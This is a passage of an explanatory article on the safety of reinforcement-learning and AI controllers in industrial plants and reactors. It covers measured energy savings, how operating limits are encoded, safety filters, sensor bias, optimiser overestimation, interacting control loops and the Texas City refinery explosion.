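With a limit of 45°F, an action with an average prediction of 44.2°F would pass if the spread was 0.5°F but fail if it was 1.0°F. The controller usually chose, from the actions that passed, the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it explored, counting uncertainty in an action's favor instead. It was therefore experimenting on occupied buildings, though only with actions it predicted would stay within the limits.

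To measure the savings, the AI and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days. The team dropped the two hours after each handover and sorted the rest by outside temperature and building load. They compared energy use only within the same group:

overall saving = sum over groups of (share of time in the group × saving in the group)

The sorting matters because weather affects energy use. If a plant uses 500 kilowatts on warm days and 400 on mild ones, a controller that happened to run on the mild days would appear to save 20% even if it had no effect.

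The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The old rules were a fairly strong baseline because they had been tuned when the buildings were prepared. This is much better evidence than a comparison with past years, but it doesn't give a figure for the whole year. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the load high, perhaps because there are fewer ways to run machines that are near full capacity.

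The evidence is also a poor guide to plants that handle dangerous materials. Luo and colleagues allowed some small violations of the 24 predicted constraints, and the AI met those constraints about as often as the old rules did. A building can tolerate slightly warm water for a while, but a boiler drum may not tolerate even a small drop below its minimum water level.

### A rod in a research reactor

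In July 2026 a team used a distant computer to adjust the power of PUR-1, Purdue University's low-power research reactor in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first used a digital control loop, a conventional automatic system, and then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model. The commands moved an auxiliary control rod to damp small power fluctuations, and nobody at the site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the remote commands throughout.

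The test involved a learned controller, but how much of the live control it performed is uncertain. The laboratory writes that the RL model ran in software that simulates the physics of the reactor, whereas Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the RL model as doing the simulating itself. Neither account gives the length of the test, the distance the rod moved or the size of the fluctuations with and without the learned part. The experiment was not meant to save energy, but it shows that a remote computer can make small adjustments to a reactor under local protection.

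*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a software copy that runs alongside the PUR-1 reactor, with PID, reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC) controllers for the same control rod. The MPC controller plans within explicit limits on the reactor's power, how quickly the power may change and how strongly the rod may affect the chain reaction. The researchers intend the system for comparing control strategies on one reactor. This could make PUR-1 more informative, because the industrial cases have no such comparison between RL and MPC.

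### Why a saving over manual control is a weak comparison

Suppose a column uses 100 tonnes of steam a day under manual control and 60 under an AI controller. The supplier can correctly report a 40% saving, regardless of how much steam well-tuned model predictive control (MPC) would have used. If MPC would have used 65 tonnes, the AI saves only about 8% relative to MPC, and if MPC would have used 55, the plant has bought a controller that uses more steam.

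Some of the gain over manual control probably comes from automation of any kind. An operator who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes has to leave them in positions that will be acceptable until the next adjustment. An automatic controller, even one that does not learn, can correct more often and, as the staff at Yokkaichi pointed out, can move both valves at once.

ENEOS can reasonably reply that it tried conventional automation first and it didn't work. This is more than most suppliers can offer, and it makes RL a sensible choice for that column. But the published accounts don't describe those attempts, including what kind of model the advanced control used, how long engineers spent tuning it and how much steam the column used before they gave up. ENEOS also chose the column because conventional control had failed there, so the result is only weak evidence about columns where conventional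 control works. Sakura himself advised against replacing PID and advanced process control in those cases.

The chiller trials have a similar gap. Luo and colleagues compared their controller with tuned rules but not with MPC. They preferred RL because MPC needs a detailed physical model of each building, which someone has to develop and maintain. That is an argument about engineering effort, and their RL controller also took a lot of work. The team spent a long time turning the building managers' knowledge into constraints, some of which conflicted so badly that no permitted action remained. They also worked out a few dozen relationships between actions and outcomes to check whether the networks had learned them.

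It seems a conventional controller could also do some of what the AI learned to do. The old rules fixed the temperature setpoint for the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The AI often chose a lower setpoint, which increased the towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more. An MPC controller or an optimiser with a decent model of the towers and chillers could find the same trade-off. In another case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and the AI learned to raise the chiller's setpoint by 2°F to compensate. Recalibrating the sensor would have had the same effect.

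Comparisons outside these plants give no reason to assume that RL would outperform other methods. In the comparison closest to a process plant, Schulte and colleagues' simulated reactor, MPC did slightly better than RL even though MPC's model was wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tests RL on simulated economic problems, which are less like a process plant, against dynamic programming, a method that calculates the best policy from a known model. Dynamic programming generally matches or beats RL where the exact calculation is feasible. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that PID and MPC still dominate practical applications, but this is weaker evidence because it could reflect habit as much as performance.

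The alternate-day design would work for this comparison, with well-tuned MPC replacing the old rules. A slow process might need alternate weeks, so that the effects of one controller fade before the other starts. Both controllers would need the same operating limits. In the chiller trials, the team found that the AI's constraints forbade some actions that the rules could take, so it relaxed those constraints. Relaxing constraints can change the measured saving even when neither controller has improved.

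### Missing failures, overrides and near misses

Companies have more reason to publish successes than disappointments. If twenty plants tried AI controllers and five saved energy, the public might hear only about those five. Nobody outside the companies knows how many trials there have been, so readers can't use the published savings to predict what the next plant will save. Reports can also leave out results from within a project. Zhan and colleagues published detailed tests from two of the four power stations that used DeepThermal, and Gamble and Gao give one average for several data centres, which could conceal a site where the AI performed badly.

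The reports say even less about how often people or software took control away from the AI. In the chiller trials, control went back to the old rules if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Trane and the AI team could also switch it off if they disliked its recommendations. An operator then had to flip a switch to restore AI control. Luo and colleagues used these handbacks to find faults in the data, but they don't report how many handbacks occurred.

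Handbacks can also distort the energy figures. If an AI controller hands back control in difficult conditions, those hours are counted under the system it is being compared with. Sorting by weather and load removes part of this bias, but hours with the same temperature and load may differ in other ways, such as a failing sensor. If the rule of dropping the two hours after each handover also covered unplanned handbacks, the comparison would leave out the recovery period. For a plant manager, the saving over all hours matters more than the saving while the AI was in control. A controller that saves 13% but runs only 70% of the time saves roughly 9% overall.

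Operators at ENEOS made no manual takeovers in the first 35 days. But one of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that during those weeks he received several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI's strategy may have been unfamiliar but harmless, and the column did stay on specification. Still, the absence of takeovers depended partly on what he told the operators. A record of each call, with the column level at the time and the reason for concern, would be more useful than the count of takeovers.

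There is no published count for the following four years. The phrase "without model-related problems" depends on ENEOS's judgment of which problems were related to the model. If a stuck valve pushed the level out of its band and the AI made matters worse, one engineer might blame the valve and another the AI. The reported drop in manual interventions at Fadhili is also inconclusive, because operators may make fewer routine adjustments now that the AI makes them but still have to step in during more serious events.

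Near misses would be the most useful missing data, since accidents are rare. Plants could report how close each important variable came to its limit, and how many demands there were on the SIS per thousand hours with the AI on and with it off. If an AI saved steam but doubled the number of demands, it would still look successful in every figure the companies have published so far.

None of the accounts of these five cases describes an accident or plant shutdown caused by the AI. This is weak evidence that the controllers are safe, because companies would not normally report such events in press releases, sponsored articles or research papers about energy savings. Accident investigations, regulators' files and the plants' own trip logs would be better sources, though the AI's role could be hard to recognise there too. If an AI controller gradually raised the level in a column until the SIS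 tripped the column, the log might record only a high-level trip. Tracing the trip to the AI would require a record of the AI's actions, the conditions in which it chose them and whether it was in control at the time.

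## Why optimisation moves a plant towards its limits

An optimiser usually saves money by running the plant at a different point, and the cheaper point is often closer to an operating limit. For example, hotter steam from a boiler lets the turbine convert more of the heat into electricity, so each extra degree saves a little fuel. This remains true up to temperatures that would ruin the pipes, so an optimiser that considers only fuel cost will choose the highest temperature it is permitted. With several such variables, the cheapest point tends to be where several limits meet.

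Some variables have a best value inside their limits. Flue-gas oxygen is one, since both too much and too little air waste fuel. An optimiser that finds the best oxygen level gains nothing by going lower. But if carbon monoxide reaches its limit before oxygen falls to its best level, the carbon monoxide limit determines the operating point here too.

### Steadier control and smaller margins

Steam temperature fluctuates, so a plant that aimed exactly for the limit would spend about half its time above it. Operators therefore keep a margin. If the temperature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the setpoint, then

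share of time above the limit = 1 − Φ(margin ÷ standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the average. Suppose the steam temperature limit is 568°C and the setpoint is 566°C. If the standard deviation is 1°C, the steam exceeds the limit 1 − Φ(2) = 2.3% of the time, or about 180 hours in a year of 8,000 operating hours. If it is 2°C, the steam exceeds the limit 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9% of the time, or about 1,270 hours. Engineers could easily mistake the second case for the first if they estimated the standard deviation from a month when the temperature varied little, because the average would still be 566°C.

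Better control reduces the standard deviation, and much of its profit comes from the owner then moving the setpoint closer to the limit. Suppose operators control the temperature by hand with a standard deviation of 4°C, and need a setpoint of 560°C to keep the time above the limit at 2.3%. A controller that cuts the deviation to 1°C can run at 566°C with the same 2.3%. If each degree saves $5 of fuel an hour, the six degrees save $240,000 a year. Conventional controllers such as MPC also increase profit this way.

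On normal days the steadier plant is arguably better, since when it exceeds the limit it does so by about 0.4°C on average, instead of 1.5°C. But it has less margin to absorb a large disturbance, such as a change of coal. The last column of the table shows what happens if such a change adds 3°C before anyone corrects for it.

| Control | Setpoint | Standard deviation | Time above 568°C | With an extra 3°C |
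|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 560°C | 4°C | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Automatic, higher setpoint | 566°C | 1°C | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Automatic, old setpoint | 560°C | 1°C | Almost none | Almost none |

The same controller can therefore make a boiler safer or less safe, depending on whether the owner keeps the extra margin or uses it to save fuel.

The normal distribution also predicts rare events poorly. With a mean of 566°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, it predicts about eight seconds a year above 571°C. A unit that suddenly loses a coal mill or its electrical load may well spend longer than that above 571°C. A standard deviation measured in steady running is therefore of little use for setting the margin needed for such events.

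### Penalties, averages, probabilities and hard limits

An optimiser's behaviour near a limit depends on how the limit is written into the problem. In the table, "excess" means how far a variable is beyond its limit.

| Form | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise reward − w × excess | Any excess that earns more than it costs |
| Limit on average cost | Average excess ≤ d | Large excesses, if they are rare |
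| Probability limit | Chance that a whole run stays within the limit ≥ 1 − ω | An excess of any size in a share ω of runs |
| Hard limit | Excess = 0 at every step | Nothing, as long as its assumptions hold |

With a penalty, the weight w determines how much breaking the limit counts against the controller. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They simulated a house with a heat pump, where one MPC and two RL algorithms had to save energy while keeping the room within temperature bounds. Switching between a penalty and a strict constraint changed energy use by 7 to 33%, while at the largest penalty weight in the comparison the three algorithms differed by at most 2%. So a controller that appears to save more energy than another may only have looser limits. The weight is also often chosen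 by trial. A review of 79 RL studies, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 reward structures with weights set this way.

If the penalty for violating a limit is too small, a reinforcement learning controller can earn more reward by violating it. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, simulated a 320 MW nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. The controller adjusted the plant's power to follow demand and had to keep two temperatures within limits. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the plant violated the limits 37% of the time. A weight of 0.4 reduced this to 0.33%, and 0.5 did slightly worse. The lowest rate, 0.15%, came from a version that raised the weights during training for as long as the policy violated the limits too often.

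Adjusting the weight like this is the usual way to enforce a limit on the average violation, and DeepThermal used it too. But an average doesn't show how large individual violations are. A controller that exceeds a limit by 1 unit for 10% of the time has the same average excess, 0.1 units, as one that exceeds it by 100 units for 0.1% of the time. For the steam pipe, the first would mean 800 hours a year at 569°C, and the second would mean 8 hours a year at 668°C, which could burst a pipe that survives the 800 hours at the lower temperature.

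Counting violations can be even more misleading. In training, Sun and colleagues counted every violation as 1, whatever its size. On that scale, the controller with the 100-unit excess scores 0.001 and the one with the 1-unit excess scores 0.1, so the more dangerous controller looks a hundred times better. Sun and colleagues did report the average size of violations separately.

One remedy is to look only at the worst outcomes. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) scores controllers for simulated industrial processes on how often they violate limits, how long they take to recover, and their conditional value at risk (the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%). In the example above, the excess averages 1 unit for one controller and 2 units for the other over the worst 5% of the time, but 1 and 100 over the worst 0.1%. Averaging the worst outcomes therefore reveals the danger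 only if the share averaged is small enough.

Bloor and colleagues conclude that process plants need limits that hold throughout a run or at its end, which a limit on expected cost can't ensure. A hard limit would do this, but sometimes no action can satisfy it. For example, a run in Liebeskind and colleagues' simulations could begin with the room already too warm, and nothing could cool it immediately because the house had no cooling. They therefore implemented the "hard" limit as a penalty with a very large weight, 1,000 for MPC. A constraint that a supplier calls hard may also be a penalty in the software, so it is worth asking.

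### How much output a margin costs

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) tested a probability limit on a simulated chemical reactor. The controller set the feed rate and the temperature of the cooling jacket ten times during a four-hour batch. The reactor had to stay below 420 K (about 147°C) for safety, and its contents had to stay below its capacity of 800 litres. Some of the model's parameters varied randomly between batches.

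Besides the usual Q, the estimate of total future reward, the program learned a second estimate for each action. This is G, the worst violation still to come in the batch. The controller looks for the action with the highest Q that also satisfies

G + b ≤ 0

Here b is the margin, which control engineers call a backoff. Pan and colleagues simulated batches and adjusted b, aiming to keep 90% of the batches within the limits.

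| Controller | Batches that violated a limit | Product per batch (moles) |
|---|---|---|
| RL without a margin | 44% | 680 |
| RL with a margin | 9% | 532 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 66% | 714 |

The margin cut violations by almost four-fifths and output by 22%. In a second simulation, of a bioreactor that makes a natural food colouring, a margin cut violations from 82% to 1% and output by less than 2%. The output lost to a safety margin evidently varies, depending on how much of the output comes from running right beside the limit.

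Pan and colleagues treat their comparison with MPC as an argument for RL, but their MPC used the parameters' nominal values and had no safety margin, or backoff. It would have been fairer to give MPC a backoff too. The results show instead that either method will often break limits if it plans for the average case.

Nine per cent is still a high rate. A plant that ran six batches a day would violate a limit about every two days, and if its SIS tripped at 420 K, most of those violations would be demands on the SIS. The percentages don't show whether the reactor exceeded the limit by one degree or by thirty. The 9% applies only if the real plant varies as the simulation did.

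### Costs that the reward leaves out

A controller can stay within every limit and still cause damage that its reward doesn't count. DeepThermal's reward, for example, contained only efficiency and NOx. Cutting the air can lower NOx while raising carbon monoxide, and if the plant doesn't measure carbon monoxide, the increase doesn't reduce the controller's reward. Cooler exhaust gas wastes less heat, but if the coal contains sulphur and the gas cools too far, acid condenses on the ducts and corrodes them. Blowing ash off the boiler tubes uses steam, so skipping it improves today's efficiency but leaves the tubes fouled next week.

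Frequent adjustments also wear out equipment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial of home heating, suggests penalising future controllers for rapid changes, to prevent constant cycling and make actuators last longer.

Metal fatigue is perhaps the clearest case of a short-term gain that leads to a later failure. Sun and colleagues warn that when a nuclear plant varies its output to follow demand, repeated temperature swings can make components fail. The same thing happens in the thick-walled parts of boilers and steam turbines. When the steam gets hotter, the inner surface of a thick pipe warms before the rest. The cooler metal around it prevents it from expanding, which compresses it. When the steam cools, the stress reverses. Enough of these cycles will start a crack and lengthen it, and it takes far fewer cycles if the temperature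 swings are larger.

Engineers commonly add up this damage with Miner's rule:

share of life used = n₁ ÷ N₁ + n₂ ÷ N₂ + …

Each n is the number of swings of a given size so far, and each N is the number of swings of that size that would break the part. Failure becomes likely as the sum approaches 1. Suppose a steam header, the thick pipe that collects steam from many tubes, can survive 10,000 swings of 40°C but only 1,000 swings of 80°C. With one small swing a day, it lasts about 27 years. An optimiser that follows electricity prices may switch to one large swing a day because that earns more, and the header would then last less than three years. Until the header cracks, the steam stays within its temperature limit and the optimiser's measured reward is higher every day.

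Including the repair bill in the reward would hardly help if the bill arrives only when the header fails, because RL discounts later costs. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a decision every 30 seconds, a cost two and a half hours away counts for 5% of its value, and a cost a day away counts for less than a trillionth. The reward has to fall as the damage happens, by a thousandth of the price of a new header for each 80°C swing. This requires a damage model, which a plant may not have for corrosion or fouling. A cap on the number of large swings per month is cruder, but engineers can check it.

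### Enforcing limits while the plant runs

Training alone may not keep a policy within its limits. Su and colleagues say that penalties and adjustable weights can only encourage a policy to respect limits, whereas methods that block or correct its actions can guarantee that it does, at least in theory. They add that these guarantees may fail on a real system that differs from the model.

The simplest safeguard is a clamp on the controller's output. The home-heating trial blocked any setpoint below 17°C, whether it came from RL or MPC. A clamp can also limit how fast an action changes:

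new action = old action + requested change, cut to between −η and +η

Clamping a value keeps only that value within limits. A minimum setpoint of 17°C keeps a house at 17°C or above only if the heating is powerful enough. Su and colleagues make the same point about power systems, where it is easy to restrict actions but hard to ensure that they lead to a safe state.

A rate clamp can fall short, as it did when Sun and colleagues tested a control scheme meant to reduce temperature swings in a reactor. They trained the controller on a simplified simulator, because the full one needed days to compute a single change in load, and then moved it to the full simulator with a clamp on changes in power. As a temperature approached its limit, the controller began to oscillate and disturbed other parts of the plant, even though the clamp kept each change in power within the allowed size. Sun and colleagues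 suspect that the simplified simulator, built from data with only smooth changes, did not capture how sharply the reactor responds to abrupt ones.

Software can also test each action before it reaches the plant and reject those that look unsafe. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) applies this to a simulated distillation column, where a large language model proposes new purity setpoints every five minutes. A copy of the simulation runs 30 minutes ahead with the proposed setpoints. If the run violates any of nine limits, the program keeps the last setpoints that passed. At one operating point, this cut the worst accumulated control error from 11.5 to 0.8.

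The test assumes that the feed disturbance stays constant for those 30 minutes and that nothing goes wrong afterwards. It also assumes that the old setpoints are still safe, which may not be true if the feed has changed since they passed. Rosenthal's copy matched the "plant" exactly because both were the same simulation, but no copy would match a real plant exactly.

A check must look far enough ahead to cover the time the plant takes to recover. Suppose the level in a tank is 90 cm and the limit is 100 cm. With the inlet valve open, the level rises by 3 cm a minute. The valve takes five minutes to close at a steady rate, during which the level rises another 7.5 cm. If the valve stays open for one more minute, the level reaches only 93 cm, so a check that looks one minute ahead would find no problem. But the level will then rise to 100.5 cm even if the valve starts to close immediately. To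 stay within the limit, the valve must start to close by the time the level reaches 92.5 cm.

A predictive safety filter handles this by searching for a safe way to continue. In the version that Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise (filtered action − proposed action)²

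subject to three conditions. The predicted states must stay within their limits for the next N steps, the actions must stay within the equipment's range, and the last state must belong to a set in which the plant can remain safely. For the tank, that could be any level below 100 cm with the valve closed. If the proposed action allows such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter uses the closest action that does. In the tank, it would begin closing the valve at 90 cm.

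*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that an RL controller can still reach the best possible safe performance with a safety filter, provided the filter is permissive enough. This disputes critics' claim that such filters reduce a controller's performance. However, the result applies to the end of training, so it doesn't rule out performance losses with an imperfect filter in a plant.

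The filter's guarantee holds only if the plant starts in a state from which a safe plan exists, the model is accurate, disturbances are no larger than the designers allowed for, the valves move as instructed, and the computer finds the answer in time. If the tank's valve actually takes seven minutes to close, the level will reach 100.5 cm even though the filter acted at 90 cm. Designers can add a margin to the filter to cover such errors. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) does this for continuous antibody production, but assumes without proof that the process stays stable when the filter changes the controller's actions.

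Yin and colleagues try to remove the need for an accurate model by training the filter with RL. They also provide a mathematical test that can certify the trained filter as safe. But the test applies only to plants with linear dynamics, and it requires the plant model that the training was meant to avoid. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem fully, although Yin and colleagues report that the filter usually performs well enough after about ten iterations.

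Gates and filters also need a margin between normal operation and the limit. In a larger series of Rosenthal's simulations, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the required product purity lay exactly on a safety limit. Earlier, rounding errors of about 0.00000001 had caused the gate to register a violation at the start of a run, so Rosenthal added a small tolerance. Even with this tolerance, an operating point where the controller behaved well became unusable. Rosenthal recommends designing the product specification, the limits and the gate's rule together. Aiming for slightly higher purity would create some margin, but purer product generally takes more steam.

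## When measurements or models are wrong

The margins and filters that keep an optimiser inside its limits all depend on measurements, and most also depend on a model. Either can be wrong because a sensor is biased, the plant or its feedstock has changed, the controller takes an action its training data didn't cover, or data arrives late or not at all. For example, suppose a safety filter starts to close a valve when a tank's measured level reaches 90 cm. If the sensor reads 10 cm low, the tank is already at its 100 cm limit when the filter acts.

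### An oxygen analyser that reads high

Feedback turns a sensor's error into an error in the plant. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes this for a device that splits water with an electric current. The controller brings the measured current to the setpoint, so if the sensor is biased,

true value = setpoint − sensor bias

On the operators' screen, the tracking looks perfect.

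Suppose a boiler's oxygen analyser reads 0.8 percentage points high. The boiler has been running at a measured 3.0% oxygen, and an AI controller lowers the target to 2.0% to save fuel. The air loop then reduces the airflow until the analyser reads 2.0%. Excess air, the air beyond what complete combustion needs, is roughly the oxygen percentage divided by (20.9 − that percentage).

| | Before | After |
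|---|---|---|
| Measured oxygen | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| True oxygen | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Excess air according to the reading | 17% | 11% |
| True excess air | 12% | 6% |

Air and fuel never mix perfectly. At 11% excess air, most of the flame may still have enough oxygen. At 6%, more pockets of the flame run short, and the fuel in them burns incompletely, leaving carbon monoxide, soot or unburned carbon. Carbon monoxide typically stays low over a wide range of oxygen levels and then climbs steeply as oxygen falls further, so the last percentage point of reduction can do far more harm than the one before it. The boiler then wastes fuel and may build up enough unburned gas to explode.

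A carbon monoxide analyser in the flue gas would reveal the error, because it measures the result of the combustion. A second oxygen analyser would help only if it didn't share the cause of the bias. One possible cause is outside air leaking into the duct ahead of the analyser. A leak equal to about 4% of the gas is enough to raise the reading from 2.2% to 3.0%, and two oxygen analysers downstream of it would both give the same wrong reading. The leak would also dilute the carbon monoxide by 4%, which is too little to hide a tenfold rise. Comparing the air flow with the fuel flow is a weaker check, because the true and measured oxygen values correspond to air flows only about 4.5% apart, and a change of coal can alter the air requirement by a similar amount.

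A bias that was present throughout the training data does less harm. If the records show carbon monoxide climbing at a measured 2.0%, the policy can learn to stay above that reading, even though the true value is 1.2%. Problems arise when a bias appears after training, or when someone removes one that was in the training data. In the chiller trials by Luo and colleagues, for example, recalibrating the sensor that read 2°F high would have made the AI's learned correction wrong.

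### Changed fuel and late readings

A repaired sensor is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and current conditions. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift and warns that it can reduce safety and availability. Some shifts are slow, as when a catalyst loses activity over months and a reactor temperature that once converted nearly all the feed no longer does. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which an RL agent keeps updating the parameters of an economic MPC model to follow such changes.

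A change of feedstock can take effect in seconds. For example, a controller might have learned to set a burner's air flow from the volume of gas when the gas was almost pure methane. One volume of methane needs two volumes of oxygen to burn, while one volume of propane needs five. If the gas now contains 10% propane, each volume needs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 volumes of oxygen, or 15% more. A burner that had 12% excess air is now about 3% short of air, although the gas flow and damper position haven't changed.

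An oxygen loop would correct this, but only after the analyser has measured the change. Delays also cause overshoot. If an AI lowers the oxygen by 0.2 points every 30 seconds until the reading reaches 2.0%, and the reading is a minute old, the true oxygen is already about 1.6% when the AI stops. A common remedy is to give the AI recent measurements and actions as input, so that it can learn to allow for changes the sensor hasn't shown yet. One project in Bloor and colleagues' survey did this for a polymerisation reactor.

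When a signal fails, some control systems hold the last good value. Suppose the oxygen reading freezes at 3.0% while the target is 2.0%. The loop's integral term then keeps closing the damper until the damper reaches its limit, while the frozen reading looks like very steady control. To prevent this, the control system has to pass on the age and quality of each reading and switch to the fallback when the reading is too old.

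### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Offline reinforcement learning can overestimate an action's value because it uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. An optimiser that picks the setting with the best predicted result can also overestimate that result, even if its model is right on average. This problem is sometimes called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

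Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, calculate how large the effect can be. If a model's errors average zero, have a typical size σ and are rarely much larger, then

expected overestimate of the chosen option ≤ 2σ × √(ln N)

where N is the number of options compared. The chiller controller compared up to 100,000 actions at each step. If the typical error were 1% of energy use, the limit would be 6.8%. If all the actions were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen one would appear to save about 4.4% when it saved nothing. The real overestimate would probably be smaller, because a model makes similar errors for similar actions, and that controller usually penalised uncertain predictions.

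Good average accuracy does little to prevent bad choices. Ma and Zhao prove that a model with a nearly perfect fit can still select the worst option available. Rare errors matter more than they seem to because an optimiser looks for the actions the model rates highest, so it tends to pick overrated ones. Suppose a model badly overrates one action in 10,000. A check of 1,000 random actions would probably miss the error, but an optimiser that compares 1,000 actions at each step could choose an overrated one in up to 10% of steps.

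Ma and Zhao therefore recommend letting the model choose and then testing its choices. In experiments on machine-learning design tasks, this kind of audit tracked the quality of later choices much better than the model's average fit did. They also argue that an audit expires when someone retrains the model or conditions drift, and that the model's own predictions can't renew it. For a plant, the equivalent would be to try the settings the AI recommends and measure the results with instruments the AI doesn't rely on.

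*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing aircraft wings, finds that a model's errors are largest away from its training data, which is where optimisation leads. A boiler's records might cover only 2.5 to 4% oxygen and show efficiency rising steadily as oxygen falls. A straight line fitted to those records would predict a further gain at 1.2%, where carbon monoxide would actually reduce efficiency. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a straight-line model passes tests of accuracy, stability and calibration, but none of the benefit it predicts for its chosen action is real.

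Filters that keep a policy near familiar data, such as DeepThermal's, address this only if the readings are right. With the biased analyser, a measured 2.0% may be common in the records while the true 1.2% has never occurred before. The filter would pass the action because it checks the measured value against those records.

A controller that keeps learning can also pick up a bias from its feedback. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studies this in simulated hopping and walking robots by adding a bias to the rewards partway through training, then scoring the policies on the true rewards. Learning can settle on the wrong policy without the erratic updates that would make an engineer suspicious.

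### Faults that feedback hides

A control loop can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits build up in the cooler of a reactor, and the temperature controller opens the cooling-water valve further to remove the same heat. If the valve starts 60% open and needs another 5 percentage points each month, the temperature stays at its setpoint for eight months. By then the valve is fully open, so the controller can't add more cooling when a warm day or an increase in feed raises the temperature.

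During those eight months, the temperature record shows no sign of the problem. An optimiser that uses only the temperature might even raise the feed rate, because the reactor seems to have a comfortable margin. MPC can avoid this if its constraints include the valve's range. A learned policy needs the valve position in its state, and its training must include periods when the valve was near the end of its travel.

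Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, demonstrated the masking on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They cut off one feed, a severe fault. The reactor pressure's and cooling-water valve position's responses to a small test signal each stayed within the range that covered 95% of normal behaviour, so separate checks on the two variables missed the fault. A statistical test that combined these two variables with the product composition distinguished the faulty runs from normal ones.

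The test used ten-hour runs, with ten runs per condition, so it isn't an alarm for operators. It also classed a step change in cooling-water temperature as normal, because the loop had compensated by moving the valve. That is reasonable for a method that detects changes in the plant's dynamics, but the compensation still used some of the valve's travel. Plants therefore also need a simple record of valve position at a given load.

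*OperAItor* (2026), which tests language-model agents on simulated plant faults, points out that one equipment fault can set off several alarms while controllers are already at their limits. An agent that treats each alarm as a separate problem might make changes that work against each other.

### Two controllers on one water supply

Controllers can also disturb each other when every sensor and model is accurate. Suppose two coolers, A and B, draw from the same water main. When one valve opens enough to add a tonne an hour to its own cooler's flow, the other cooler loses half a tonne an hour. Once a minute, each controller adjusts its own valve to change the flow by 1.5 times its flow error.

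If B's valve stays fixed and A's flow is 4 tonnes an hour too low, A's controller adds 6. The flow is then 2 too high, and the next correction leaves it 1 too low. The error halves each minute, so A's controller is stable when it works alone, and so is B's.

Now suppose both controllers are active, and A is 4 short while B has 4 too much. A's valve adds 6 and B's removes 6. A gains another 3 because B is drawing less, so it goes from 4 short to 5 over.

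| Minute | A's flow error, B's valve fixed | A's flow error, both active | B's flow error, both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| 1 | +2 | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | −1 | −6.3 | +6.3 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −(−7.8) = +7.8 | −7.8 |

The swings grow by 25% a minute until the valves reach their stops. In general, if each controller corrects by k times its error and the share lost to the other cooler is c, a difference between the two flows changes each minute by a factor of

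1 − k × (1 + c)

The swings die out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. With k = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the factor is −1.25. Reducing k to 0.75 changes it to −0.125, and the swings vanish almost at once. Engineers can also make one controller much slower than the other, or use one MPC controller to manage both valves.

The same can happen with shared steam or fuel. Engineers would miss it if they tested AI controllers one at a time or trained each in a simulator that keeps the others' behaviour fixed. Introducing AI agents one subsection at a time, as Yokogawa did at Fadhili, at least gives engineers a chance to notice an interaction when it starts.

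### The false level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI controller was involved. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were starting up a 52-metre distillation tower and overfilled it with flammable liquid while their screen showed a liquid level of less than three metres.

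The level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower, and it wasn't calibrated for the density of the hot liquid. After the liquid rose above that range, the reading slowly fell.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
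| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 13:14 the liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. The relief valves opened and released it into a drum with a stack open to the air. Flammable liquid came out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded about six minutes later.

The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right to him. A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm at 2.4 metres, but its worn parts had jammed, and he took the lack of an alarm as confirmation of the reading. The sight glass on the tower was too dirty to read. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter before the start-up, but supervisors had postponed the repair.

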